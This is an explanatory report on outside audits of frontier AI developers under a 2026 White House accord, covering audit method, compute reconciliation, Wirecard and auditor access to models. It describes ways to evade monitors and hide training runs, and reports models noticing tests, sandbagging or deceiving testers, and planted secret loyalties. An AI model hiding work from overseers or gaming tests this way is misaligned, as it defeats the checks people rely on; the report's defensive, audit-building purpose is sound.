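# Outside auditors with privileged access to AI developers: who should get in, and how their audits could be verified

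## What an outside audit of an AI developer is

In an outside audit of an AI developer, people who do not work for the company check its claims about the safety and security of its AI. Developers here are companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The auditors can see things that customers and the public cannot, such as internal logs and unreleased models, and can question staff. They then report a conclusion for others to rely on. Accounting firms have long done this for company finances. Audits of AI developers began a few years ago at most, and specialists still disagree about which existing reviews count as audits.

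The question became practical on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI business now belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

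The Accord commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and that keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An outside "auditor or evaluator" who independently assesses the same controls.
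4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the document carries no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding" and its text allows that lawmakers might codify the steps later. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the administration has also set up a task force that will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, so by around the start of February 2027.

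A White House statement on 3 December, carried by CNA (2026), gave the dates. By 31 December 2026 each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced how it will put technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. This order is a little odd, because the auditors may arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to audit against. An auditor that helps write those standards will later be checking its own work.

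The Accord leaves much else open. It neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), and it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan 2026, *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*). The four layers also don't specify what an auditor may see. The auditor's report is promised only to the board committee, which fits poorly with the purpose Zuckerberg gave, of building the American people's and the companies' customers' confidence in the technology (IANS, *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence*). So far as press coverage shows, none of the six companies had named an auditor under the Accord by 6 December 2026. Anthropic had already announced in mid-September that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company.

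### Three parties and four parts

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. An audit involves the developer, the auditor and whoever relies on the result, such as a hospital choosing a model, an insurer, a regulator or the public. It consists of a claim, a criterion, evidence and a conclusion.

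A developer could plausibly claim that its monitoring covers all internal use of its model. Outsiders have reason to care about this claim because a developer may run its most dangerous systems only in-house.

The auditor first has to make the claim precise enough that it could be shown to be false. "Use" could include automated agents that write code overnight, or only employees typing questions. "The model" may or may not include the half-trained versions that researchers try out. "Covers" could mean that software keeps a log, or that somebody reads what the software flags.

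The auditor next needs a criterion, the standard against which to judge the claim. It can come from the developer's own safety policy, from regulation or from industry practice. Suppose the auditor settles on the criterion that, between 1 October and 31 December, every request to any version of the model from any company system had to pass through the monitor, and a person had to look at each alert within a day. The auditor also has to decide how large a gap would change the decision of someone relying on the report. Auditors call this threshold materiality.

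The monitor's own log isn't enough evidence, because requests that never reached the monitor leave no trace there. So the auditor wants a second record that the monitoring team does not control, such as usage counts from the computers that run the model. Suppose the counts show 41 million requests and the log holds 40 million. The missing million may be harmless repeats, or they may come from one research group that reaches the model by another route. If that group runs agents with permission to change the company's code, this 2.4% of the traffic could account for most of the risk. The auditor must therefore establish that the company has left out nothing that matters, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem.

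The auditors might then conclude that the monitor received about 98% of requests in the period, that one research group bypassed it until mid-December, and that the finding holds only until the company opens a new route to the model. Conditions like the last one are necessary because AI systems change constantly, and a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. In a good report, the auditors would also state how much confidence to place in it, and Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale for this, the AI Assurance Levels.

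That conclusion does not establish that the model is safe, or even that the monitor would recognise sabotage, which is a separate claim and needs its own evidence. Financial audits are often misread in a similar way. Much of the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise less than that.

Under this scheme, the Accord is weakest on the criterion. Its outside auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but the company decides what its controls are intended to do. A company that intends them to do little can pass easily. The signatories have promised to meet regularly and agree on standards, and much of the audits' value depends on whether they do.

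### Tests, internal reviews and inspections

People use the word "audit" loosely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves it for checks of the technology itself and prefers "assurance" for a wider review that also covers the company's processes, partly because "audit" sounds punitive and backward-looking. Other writers call the whole wider review an audit. The Accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" could fit either meaning, and which one applies affects what a company has promised.

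A model test measures something about a model, such as how often it agrees to help with a cyberattack. Such a test can serve as evidence in an audit, but it isn't an audit on its own, because an audit checks a claim against a standard and a test can be run without either. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews the literature on audits of whole AI systems, including whether the auditors were independent and whether they used a standard systematically. More than half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role, and the criteria varied widely. The review concludes that these "audits" are closer to evaluations.

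The evaluators themselves used to insist on the distinction. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some people took it for an auditor. In a statement about that work METR denied having audited either model. It gave several reasons:

- It had worked under confidentiality agreements, with neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.
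- Nobody formally expected its findings to affect the decision to release.
- It lacked the access for a proper evaluation. With GPT-4 it could not fine-tune the model (train it further on a specific task), and it never had the final version that OpenAI released.

METR called the exercises informal pilots of what an audit might involve.

Practice has changed since then, though unevenly. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, count METR's later review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels. They also hold that frontier AI auditing in their full sense, with deep and secure access to non-public information, did not yet exist in December 2025. Under the September 2026 arrangement at Anthropic, Accenture's evaluators will have access like an employee's, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*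 (2026). Some evaluators now publish their reports in full. Of the items on METR's old list, access and the freedom to publish have improved at some companies, but formal influence over release decisions has changed less. Under the Accord, the auditor's report goes to a board committee that must make sure problems are fixed, but no one outside the company is given the power to delay a release.

An internal review can be excellent, and internal reviewers have better access than any outsider will get. But their employer wants to ship the product, and outside readers can't tell how much that affected the review. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (2026) ranks reviewers by independence on four levels. From lowest to highest, they are the system or its operators reviewing themselves, a second team in the same organisation, an outside organisation that the audited company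 pays, and a third party such as a regulator or an insurer. The Accord's internal team is on the second level and its hired auditor is on the third. Independence is only one of the protocol's three measures, and the overall grade is the lowest of the three, so a fully independent auditor who works from the company's own summaries gets a low grade.

A law can require a company to admit government inspectors, whereas a company chooses whether to admit a hired auditor and can negotiate the terms. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test models by agreement with developers, and have found safety problems that the developers fixed before release. Brundage and colleagues still want private auditors to do most of the work, under public oversight. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep the specialists, and that spreading the work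 out keeps any single institution from controlling the scrutiny of AI.

### Why publishing more does not settle it

Developers could publish more than they do. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now". But the monitoring claim shows the limits of publishing everything and letting anyone check. If a developer published the rules its monitor uses to flag suspicious behaviour, people could use them to evade the monitor. Publishing the request logs would expose unreleased research and perhaps customers' data, and most readers couldn't make sense of 40 million log entries anyway.

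Brundage and colleagues expect a growing share of the important facts to be private. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems in-house or offer them only to selected customers, so tests of public products would miss them. Criminals and states already misuse AI, which gives developers a fair reason to withhold details. Some already do this with their analyses of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon. Testers will learn less from the final answers of systems in which several models interact. More capable models may also deceive testers or deliberately underperform.

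An audit shifts the need for trust from the developer to the auditor. This is a gain only if the auditor has less reason than the developer to distort the truth and the skill to find it. Supporters think a market could help here. A piece in Fortune (2026) argued that independent verification could become a trusted signal, as financial audits did, and that insurers could then begin to cover the largest AI risks, which they struggle to price without outside evidence.

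### The case that the science is not ready

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", by Eastland's account. He thinks making AI safe is the developers' job, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, and regards much of the current fear as a panic. Many evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down, and some in the administration doubted that these evaluators would judge neutrally.

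The objection is serious even without the word "pseudoscience", because evaluators make much of it themselves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether test results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers cannot yet properly evaluate even the simplest AI systems, and that results get noisier as systems grow more complex. Models also increasingly notice when they are being tested. Evaluations can be rushed too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release but got four. According to AEF-1, the voluntary standard under which SecureBio reported this, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

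Supporters concede most of this but answer that the alternative is worse evidence. Stosz considers evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Mallen says, for example, that they provide fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not doing so to pursue some long-term goal beyond it.

The objection also applies much more strongly to some audits than others. The science of forecasting whether a model will behave well in the world is young, but people have long known how to check records. An auditor can therefore do sound work now on questions such as whether every internal request passed through a monitor last quarter. The Accord also covers whether "detection" works. To test that, somebody has to feed the monitor examples of bad behaviour and argue that they resemble the real thing, which depends on the immature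 science. A careful report would give its findings on monitoring coverage and detection different degrees of confidence.

People who think AI is more dangerous than Sacks does have a different complaint. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that outside evaluation reverses the burden of proof, because developers may carry on until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous, when they should have to prove that it is safe. This objection applies quite well to model testing but less well to an audit, where the developer has to state a claim and produce the evidence for it. However, the developer has to prove only what it claims, and the Accord does not require any company to claim that its models are safe.

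## What financial auditors can check at an AI developer

Many of a developer's claims are about things it has paid for, such as chips, electricity and staff. Listed companies such as Google, Meta and Nvidia already pay accounting firms to test claims like these in their accounts every year.

### The steps of a financial audit

When a company's managers publish accounts, they make implied claims, called assertions, which the auditor tests. If the accounts show $5 billion of AI chips, the managers are asserting that the chips exist, that the company owns them, that the list leaves none out and that $5 billion is a fair value. Each assertion needs its own test. To check existence, the auditor picks chips from the list and looks for them in the data centre. To check completeness, the auditor starts from a source outside the list, such as a supplier's delivery records, and checks that each delivery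 reached the accounts. With assets, auditors mostly worry about existence, because managers have more reason to inflate assets than to hide them. At an AI developer, the worrying errors would mostly be omissions, so the auditor would have to treat chips more as accountants treat debts, which managers like to hide.

Financial auditors often set the materiality threshold at around 5% of pre-tax profit, or perhaps 0.5% to 1% of revenue or spending if the company makes no profit. A developer that spends $20 billion a year might have a threshold of $100 million or more, and much that matters for AI safety costs less than that.

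The auditor then assesses where a material error is most likely. A common textbook formula is:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that an error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too. Suppose the auditor will accept a 5% chance of overlooking a material error in the chip figures, and estimates an 80% chance that such an error arises and a 50% chance that the company's checks miss it. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 12.5%. Auditors often use words like "high" and "low" instead of numbers, but they still need to do more direct testing when the company's checks are weaker.

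The auditor judges the developer's internal checks by testing them. For chip purchases, this could mean taking a few dozen orders and seeing whether someone with authority approved each one and whether a different person matched the invoice to the delivery.

To check important figures, the auditor also writes to outsiders, such as the company's banks and suppliers, a procedure called confirmation. In the US, auditors of listed companies follow *AS 2310*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects those auditors. The current version applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The auditor must choose which items to confirm, send the request directly to someone who knows the facts, and receive the reply directly. If the reply goes to the company instead, the auditor has to ask for it again. The auditor must treat a spoken reply as no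 reply. An unexpected return address or a missing signature may be a sign of tampering. The auditor can also leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in, which gives better evidence but gets fewer replies. The PCAOB rewrote these rules partly because its inspectors kept finding faults in how auditors used confirmations, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2023).

An auditor could send a cloud provider a blank form to fill in with the number of chip-hours the developer used last year. This works only for providers the auditor knows about. To find the others, the auditor would have to search the developer's bank payments for unfamiliar suppliers.

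The auditor ends by giving an opinion on the accounts. A clean or "unqualified" opinion means the accounts are fair in all material respects. A qualified opinion means they are fair except for a problem that the auditor describes. An adverse opinion means the accounts as a whole are misleading. If the auditor could not get enough evidence and the gap might affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor issues a disclaimer, declining to give an opinion.

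### Assurance on things other than accounts

Accountants also report on matters outside the accounts, such as companies' greenhouse-gas emissions. The main international standard for this work, ISAE 3000, allows two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor states a positive conclusion, for example that the emissions figure is fairly stated. Limited assurance rests on less work, often mainly questions to staff and checks that the numbers look plausible. The auditor says only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the figure is wrong. Readers can easily mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance.

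ISAE 3000 also requires suitable criteria, which must be complete, neutral and clear, among other things. This could help with the White House Accord, under which auditors assess whether controls operate "as intended". A firm that takes ISAE 3000 seriously should refuse the job until the developer has written down how its controls are meant to work, in enough detail that an auditor could find that they don't work that way.

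SOC 2 is closer to what AI developers need, and many software companies already have SOC 2 reports. The American accountants' professional body, the AICPA, designed it for companies that handle other people's data. An accounting firm examines the company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are well designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. A Type 2 report could show that only authorised staff could access a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) between January and June, but not what the model does when someone asks it for help with a cyberattack.

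Some firms are trying to combine the two kinds of checking. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an offering from the AICPA and the company AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Desai runs an assurance firm that sells this kind of work, and so has an interest in its success, but retesting every quarter is an improvement on an annual report.

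### Which claims leave a money trail

| Claim | Records an accountant can check | What the records leave open |
|---|---|---|
| We have this many chips | Invoices, delivery records, leases, a count on site | Chips that an affiliate holds |
| We rent computing power only from these providers | Bank payments, confirmations from the providers | Capacity that a partner supplies in exchange for shares |
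| Our data centres drew this much power | Electricity bills, meter readings | Which work the chips were doing |
| This many people work on safety | Payroll, contracts, time records | Whether their work is safety work, and whether it is any good |
| We spent the sum we promised on safety | Ledgers, invoices, records of who used which chips | What counts as "safety" |
| We have disclosed our deals with related companies | Share registers, contracts, board minutes | Spoken side agreements |

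Safety spending is probably the easiest of these claims to game. A developer could promise to spend $500 million on safety and count the salaries of engineers who make the model better at following instructions, even though that work also makes the model sell better. An accountant can add up the payroll and catch employees who are counted twice, but someone else first has to define safety spending narrowly enough that two accountants would classify the same employees in the same way.

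Deals with related companies matter because AI developers, chip makers and cloud providers often own parts of one another. A cloud provider with a large stake in a developer has a reason to give auditors answers that favor the developer. The PCAOB standard requires auditors to consider the motives and objectivity of whoever confirms a figure. It also suggests confirming the terms of complex or unusual deals, including any side agreements, where the risk is high.

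Several researchers want to use records like these to find undeclared training runs. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models a developer who evades a strict treaty by spreading a run over many small sites, each with no more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The hardware would cost about $31 million for a run of 10^25 operations, the size at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties. It would cost about $441 million for a run the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and $3.8 billion for 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. Rahman argues that purchases on this scale are easy to detect when private companies in market economies make them. Governments could audit organisations suspected of splitting up purchases, much as they catch people who split bank deposits to stay under reporting limits.

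This seems right for the billion-dollar cases. But $31 million is far below the materiality threshold in a leading developer's financial audit. The auditor could see the invoice, confirm that the company paid it, and have no reason to ask what the chips were for. Rahman's cost estimates could also be too high or too low, because they extrapolate well beyond the largest published runs that used these methods.

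### Reconciling the chips

A large developer that wanted to hide a run would probably find it simpler to use chips it already has. To look for such a run, an auditor can compare the work the chips could have done with the work the developer declares. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips for a full year, and declares training runs, research and customer use that add up to about 745 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). The auditor estimates that the chips were busy 85% of the time:

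100,000 chips × 8,760 hours × 0.85 = 744.6 million chip-hours

The two figures agree, but the 85% use rate is only an estimate. If the true rate was 90%, the chips did another 43.8 million chip-hours of work. A training run on 20,000 chips for 90 days takes 20,000 × 90 × 24 = 43.2 million chip-hours, so a five-point error in the use rate could hide it.

That would be a big run. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives a formula for converting such figures into operations: the chip's peak speed × utilisation × seconds × number of chips. Utilisation here means the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves while busy, not the share of hours it is busy. If the chips are H100s, which peak at about 990 trillion operations per second, and they reach 40% of that speed, the hidden run comes to about 6 × 10^25 operations. The research group Epoch AI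 estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25.

At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour, the missing work would have cost about $88 million. A financial auditor using a $100 million threshold could reasonably accept an omission of that size. An audit of computing power therefore needs its own threshold, in chip-hours, set with dangerous training runs in mind.

The auditor also has to check the time when the chips were supposedly idle, because the other 15% of the year amounts to 131.4 million chip-hours, enough for three such runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) aims for declared uses to account for close to 100% of the computing that took place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) goes further and proposes that declared work should add up to the data centres' total capacity, with special processors confirming which chips were idle or offline.

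Measuring compute in chip-hours avoids one source of honest disagreement. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who declares a run of 10^25 operations when the chips did 1.5 × 10^25. An auditor who counted operations would find a 50% gap even though the operator had not lied.

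The most useful step is to get the use rate from someone else's records instead of estimating it. If the developer rents its chips, auditors can use the provider's bill, since the provider has good reason to charge for all the hours used. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) tests how well this can work for companies that buy AI services. The study added unrecorded use to a cloud bill, up to 8% on top of the recorded use, along with price changes, rounding, idle reserved capacity and use that slipped into the next billing period. After removing these other differences, its method recovered the unrecorded use to within 0.24 percentage points of the bill. If the same precision held for the 744.6 million chip-hours, the unexplained part would shrink to about 1.8 million, or less than four days on 20,000 chips.

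A real developer would be harder to audit, because nobody in the study was trying to defeat the method and the bill came from an outside seller. Google mostly trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, so there's no such bill to compare. Avellar and Grunewald, who propose auditing cloud providers' logs and bills to enforce export controls, rate these audits as only moderately effective. They point out that documents can be false and that a customer can spread its work over several providers that don't share information.

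For chips that the developer owns, the electricity bill is a weak check on hidden work. A meter records only total energy, which combines the declared work, any hidden work and overheads such as cooling. The operator can reduce the energy each calculation uses, for instance with less precise numbers or a lower voltage, and use the saved energy for hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates from measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chips that, in the worst case, a power record can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work in a less precise format runs faster. A schedule designed to match an honest run's energy use hid at least 41%.

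The limit falls to 5.9% in the most restricted case, where the auditor can also rerun the declared work under known conditions. With 100,000 chips, that still leaves room for the equivalent of about 52 million chip-hours, slightly more than the hidden run in the example. The power bill is better suited to catching crude lies, such as a claim that a data centre is closed when it is drawing 50 megawatts.

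The auditor also has to count the chips, because overlooking 5,000 chips hides as many hours as a five-point error in the use rate. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment in which three men linked to the server maker Super Micro allegedly fooled inspectors with dummy servers that carried makers' labels and serial-number stickers, while the real machines had gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. An accountant who only counted boxes and read stickers would have passed that site, so somebody on the audit team should check that the machines run.

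Even if the total chip-hours are correct, the developer could have mislabelled some of the work, for example by logging a hidden run as customer traffic. Accountants have an advantage over engineers here because they can compare the logged traffic with what customers paid. If the developer reports 300 million chip-hours spent serving customers but its revenue would explain only 250 million, the auditor has reason to ask about the difference. Free users and discounts make this comparison rough.

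### How many records to check

No auditor can read every record, so they take samples. Suppose a fraction *p* of the records is faulty. The chance that one random record is sound is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* random records are all sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the auditor will accept a chance β of seeing no fault at all, the sample has to be at least

*n* = ln(β) / ln(1 − *p*)

For β = 0.05 and *p* = 1%, this gives 299, so if 1% of the records are faulty, checking 299 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. With the 12.5% detection risk from the earlier example, 207 would be enough. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Rarer faults require larger samples. If only 0.01% of the records are faulty, the auditor needs to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding one.

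A clean sample is weaker evidence than people tend to assume. If an auditor checks a random sample of 299 records from a log of 40 million and finds no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records are faulty, which still allows for almost 400,000 faulty records.

The formula also assumes that every record could have been selected. In the earlier example, no sample of the monitor's log could have included the million requests missing from it, so auditors have to do the reconciliation before they sample.

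The sample size calculation also assumes that the auditor will recognise a fault on sight. If someone has disguised the faulty records so well that the auditor notices only one in ten of those examined, a 1% fault rate is as hard to detect as a 0.1% rate, and the sample has to grow from 299 records to 2,995. If the auditor can't recognise any of the faulty records, no sample is large enough.

A developer hiding a training run might need to falsify very few records, because the run could be a single entry among millions in the system that assigns jobs to chips. Financial auditors normally handle this problem by examining all the largest items and sampling the rest, but the developer could split the run into smaller jobs. If the 43.2 million chip-hours became 4,320 jobs of 10,000 chip-hours each, in a log of 10 million jobs, an auditor would need to sample about 6,900 random records for a 95%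 chance of hitting one. An auditor with good software could do that, but would also have to tell a piece of a hidden run from a normal research job, which an accountant probably can't do.

### Wirecard, where the confirmations came through the wrong hands

Wirecard was a German payments company worth €24 billion at its peak in 2018. It became insolvent in June 2020 after disclosing that half its revenue and most of its profit did not exist, as reported in The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY’s Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024). The accounting firm EY had given it clean audit opinions for close to a decade.

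Much of the false revenue supposedly came from partner companies in Asia and the Middle East that processed card payments for Wirecard. Large sums were supposedly held at a bank in Singapore, in accounts managed by a trustee called Citadelle. EY received balance confirmations from an outside party, as it should, but they came from the trustee rather than the bank. Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager, told the court that he had forged bank statements and confirmations in Citadelle's name, which Citadelle then sent to EY, according to The Irish Times (2023).

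EY failed for several years to request crucial account information from the bank OCBC. The head of audit at a rival firm, quoted in The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, found the lapse hard to believe because "Cash is easy to audit." Fortune (2020) reported that OCBC later said neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there.

After the Financial Times questioned the revenue, Wirecard's supervisory board hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) shows what an auditor can do when the independent record is missing. KPMG could trace €85 million of the partners' payments on statements from Wirecard's own bank. For another €1 billion or so, it had only confirmations from the trustee, who had ended the relationship and stopped answering. Almost all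 the documents were electronic copies that KPMG could not authenticate. The balances in the trust accounts had moved closely in line with the reported revenue, but KPMG noted that both sets of figures came from Wirecard's accounting. It concluded that it could not determine whether the revenue existed.

EY eventually tried a better test by asking Wirecard to move €440 million in four instalments to prove that the accounts were real, but Wirecard kept delaying the payments, according to The National. In June 2020 two banks in the Philippines, where €1.9 billion had supposedly gone, told EY that the paperwork was "spurious". EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts.

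Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years. The regulator found negligence, some of it gross, but did not establish criminal intent. In October 2026 Germany's top civil court ruled that investors can't pursue EY in their main joint case but can still sue it for breaching its audit duties, according to wallstreet-online's *BGH weist Beschwerden von Anlegern zurück*. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* reports that the criminal court plans to give its verdict on the former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two others on 14 January 2027. Braun denies any involvement.

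A developer's auditor could easily repeat EY's mistake. Usage logs that the developer exports and emails over are no more reliable than the trustee's letters, even if a cloud provider originally produced them. The auditor should get the figures directly from whoever runs the machines, and should ask for something hard to fake at short notice, as EY did with the €440 million. For chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking some at random and requiring the owner to send them back.

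### What accountants cannot judge, and how they could rely on specialists

Accounting skills are not enough to check claims about what a model does. An accountant can confirm that a developer ran 40 safety tests before release, that the tests used the version it released, and that a named manager approved the results. Other experts are needed to judge whether those tests would reveal a model that helps people make pathogens, or one that behaves well only when it detects a test. They are also needed to judge whether a training method is dangerous or a security system would keep out a foreign intelligence service.

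Accountants already sign opinions that depend on expertise they lack, relying on actuaries to check pension liabilities and geologists to check oil reserves. Auditing standards allow this if the accountants assess the specialist's competence and objectivity, agree on the scope of the work, and check that the results make sense and the underlying data are sound. The firm that signs remains responsible for the opinion. ISAE 3000 also requires the partner in charge to understand the subject well enough to take on that responsibility. Few accounting partners today understand dangerous-capability tests that well.

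Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or consortia when one organisation lacks all the expertise an audit needs. An accounting firm could lead and hire model testers, which would give the audit established procedures and a firm with money to lose if it goes wrong. But the firm might pass on a specialist's report it can't assess, under a name the public associates with financial audits. If a specialist auditor led and hired accountants to check the records, the person signing the report would understand the part that deals with the model's dangers, but small specialist groups have less experience of managing large audits and less money to pay for mistakes.

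A joint report with separately signed conclusions may be the better arrangement for now. The accountants would vouch for the chip count, the spending and the approvals, and the specialists for the tests. The specialists would still need the accountants to check, through release records and access logs, that the model they received is the one the company runs, and the accountants would need the specialists to tell them which of the 10 million jobs in the log look like training.

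## How much specialist auditors need to see

Specialist auditors usually need to examine the model itself as well as the company's records, and developers guard their models more closely than their accounts. Most of the debate is about how much of the model an auditor may see. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model requests and read its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect and change everything inside the model. Grey-box access is anything in between. Many audit questions are about how a company built and uses a model, so auditors also need access to documents, logs and staff. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this "outside-the-box" access.

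### What each kind of access adds

To check a developer's claim that its new model won't help amateurs break into other people's computers, an auditor who can only read the model's answers can send thousands of requests and count how often it helps. The count depends on which version of the model the auditor gets. Customers normally reach a model through filters that block some requests and answers, so a refusal may come from a filter that a clever attacker could get around. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts several extras as black-box access, including a version of the model without safety training, a switch that turns the filters off, and the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

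Output probabilities let an auditor measure how likely the model was to answer differently. A model writes its text piece by piece, and before each one it calculates a probability for every possible next piece. Suppose it refuses to help with a break-in but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting its reply with "Sure, here's how". An auditor who sees only the replies would have to send the request about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of getting that reply at least once, while an auditor who can read the probabilities has to send it only once.

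Activations are the numbers a model calculates from its weights while handling a request. They can show things the model doesn't write down, such as signs that it has recognised a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of models trained to translate activations into English. During Anthropic's checks of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the translations revealed cases where the model had apparently recognised a test without mentioning it. An auditor who saw only the answers would have taken the good behaviour in those cases at face value. The translations sometimes contain false details, so the researchers look for recurring themes and confirm them by other methods.

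An auditor with the weights can also calculate which changes to a request would push the model hardest towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing at phrasings.

Fine-tuning shows what the model could do after a little more training. Developers train models to withhold harmful abilities, but the abilities often remain, and Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples brought them back. This matters if someone steals the model or if customers are allowed to fine-tune it. An auditor can run this kind of test without seeing the weights if the developer does the training on the auditor's examples. Charnock and colleagues therefore class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. An auditor can have a later kind of access without having all the earlier ones.

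Training data can explain a model's behavior. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English requests in Russian. Translations of the model's activations suggested that it had taken the users for native Russian speakers, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired requests translated into English with replies still in the original language. An outsider without access to the data could have reported the Russian replies but not their cause. Training data can also reveal sabotage. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), an AI reviewer flagged planted training examples, although audits of the model's answers had mostly missed their effects.

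Checkpoints are copies of the model that the developer saved at different stages of training. They let an auditor see when a behaviour appeared and whether a later fix removed it. They also help establish whether the version the auditor tested is close to the released one, since models can change a lot in the last weeks before release.

Logs of internal use record what the model did in real work. In the earlier example of a monitor that missed a million requests, no amount of testing the model would have uncovered the gap. Source code can reveal what could happen in the future, such as whether the monitor skips every request that arrives through a particular tool. Access to the code also saves auditors time, because fine-tuning a large model depends on settings that the developer may have spent weeks or months finding.

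Governance records, such as minutes, approvals and risk reports, show who knew about a problem when the company made a decision. A model can pass every test even though a manager approved its release before the results came in. Staff interviews can show whether people work as the records describe. An engineer might mention that everyone uses the unmonitored route because the monitored one is slow. The auditor then has to check this against the logs, much as a financial auditor can't rely on a spoken confirmation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have all of this, in proportion to the scope of the audit and the confidence it is meant to give. They warn that an auditor who examines one component on its own can draw the wrong conclusion about the whole company.

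### The argument over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors can't do a rigorous audit from a model's answers alone. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so failing to find a problem doesn't prove that none exists. Their choice of questions also biases the result, and a developer who learns the questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match how it reached the answer.

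Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. An auditor who sees only the model's answers can collect examples and look for pandering. An auditor who also sees the activations can test whether they encode the user's being conservative or liberal. If nobody can read this from the activations, that is much stronger evidence that the model won't pander on that basis. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading activations are imperfect.

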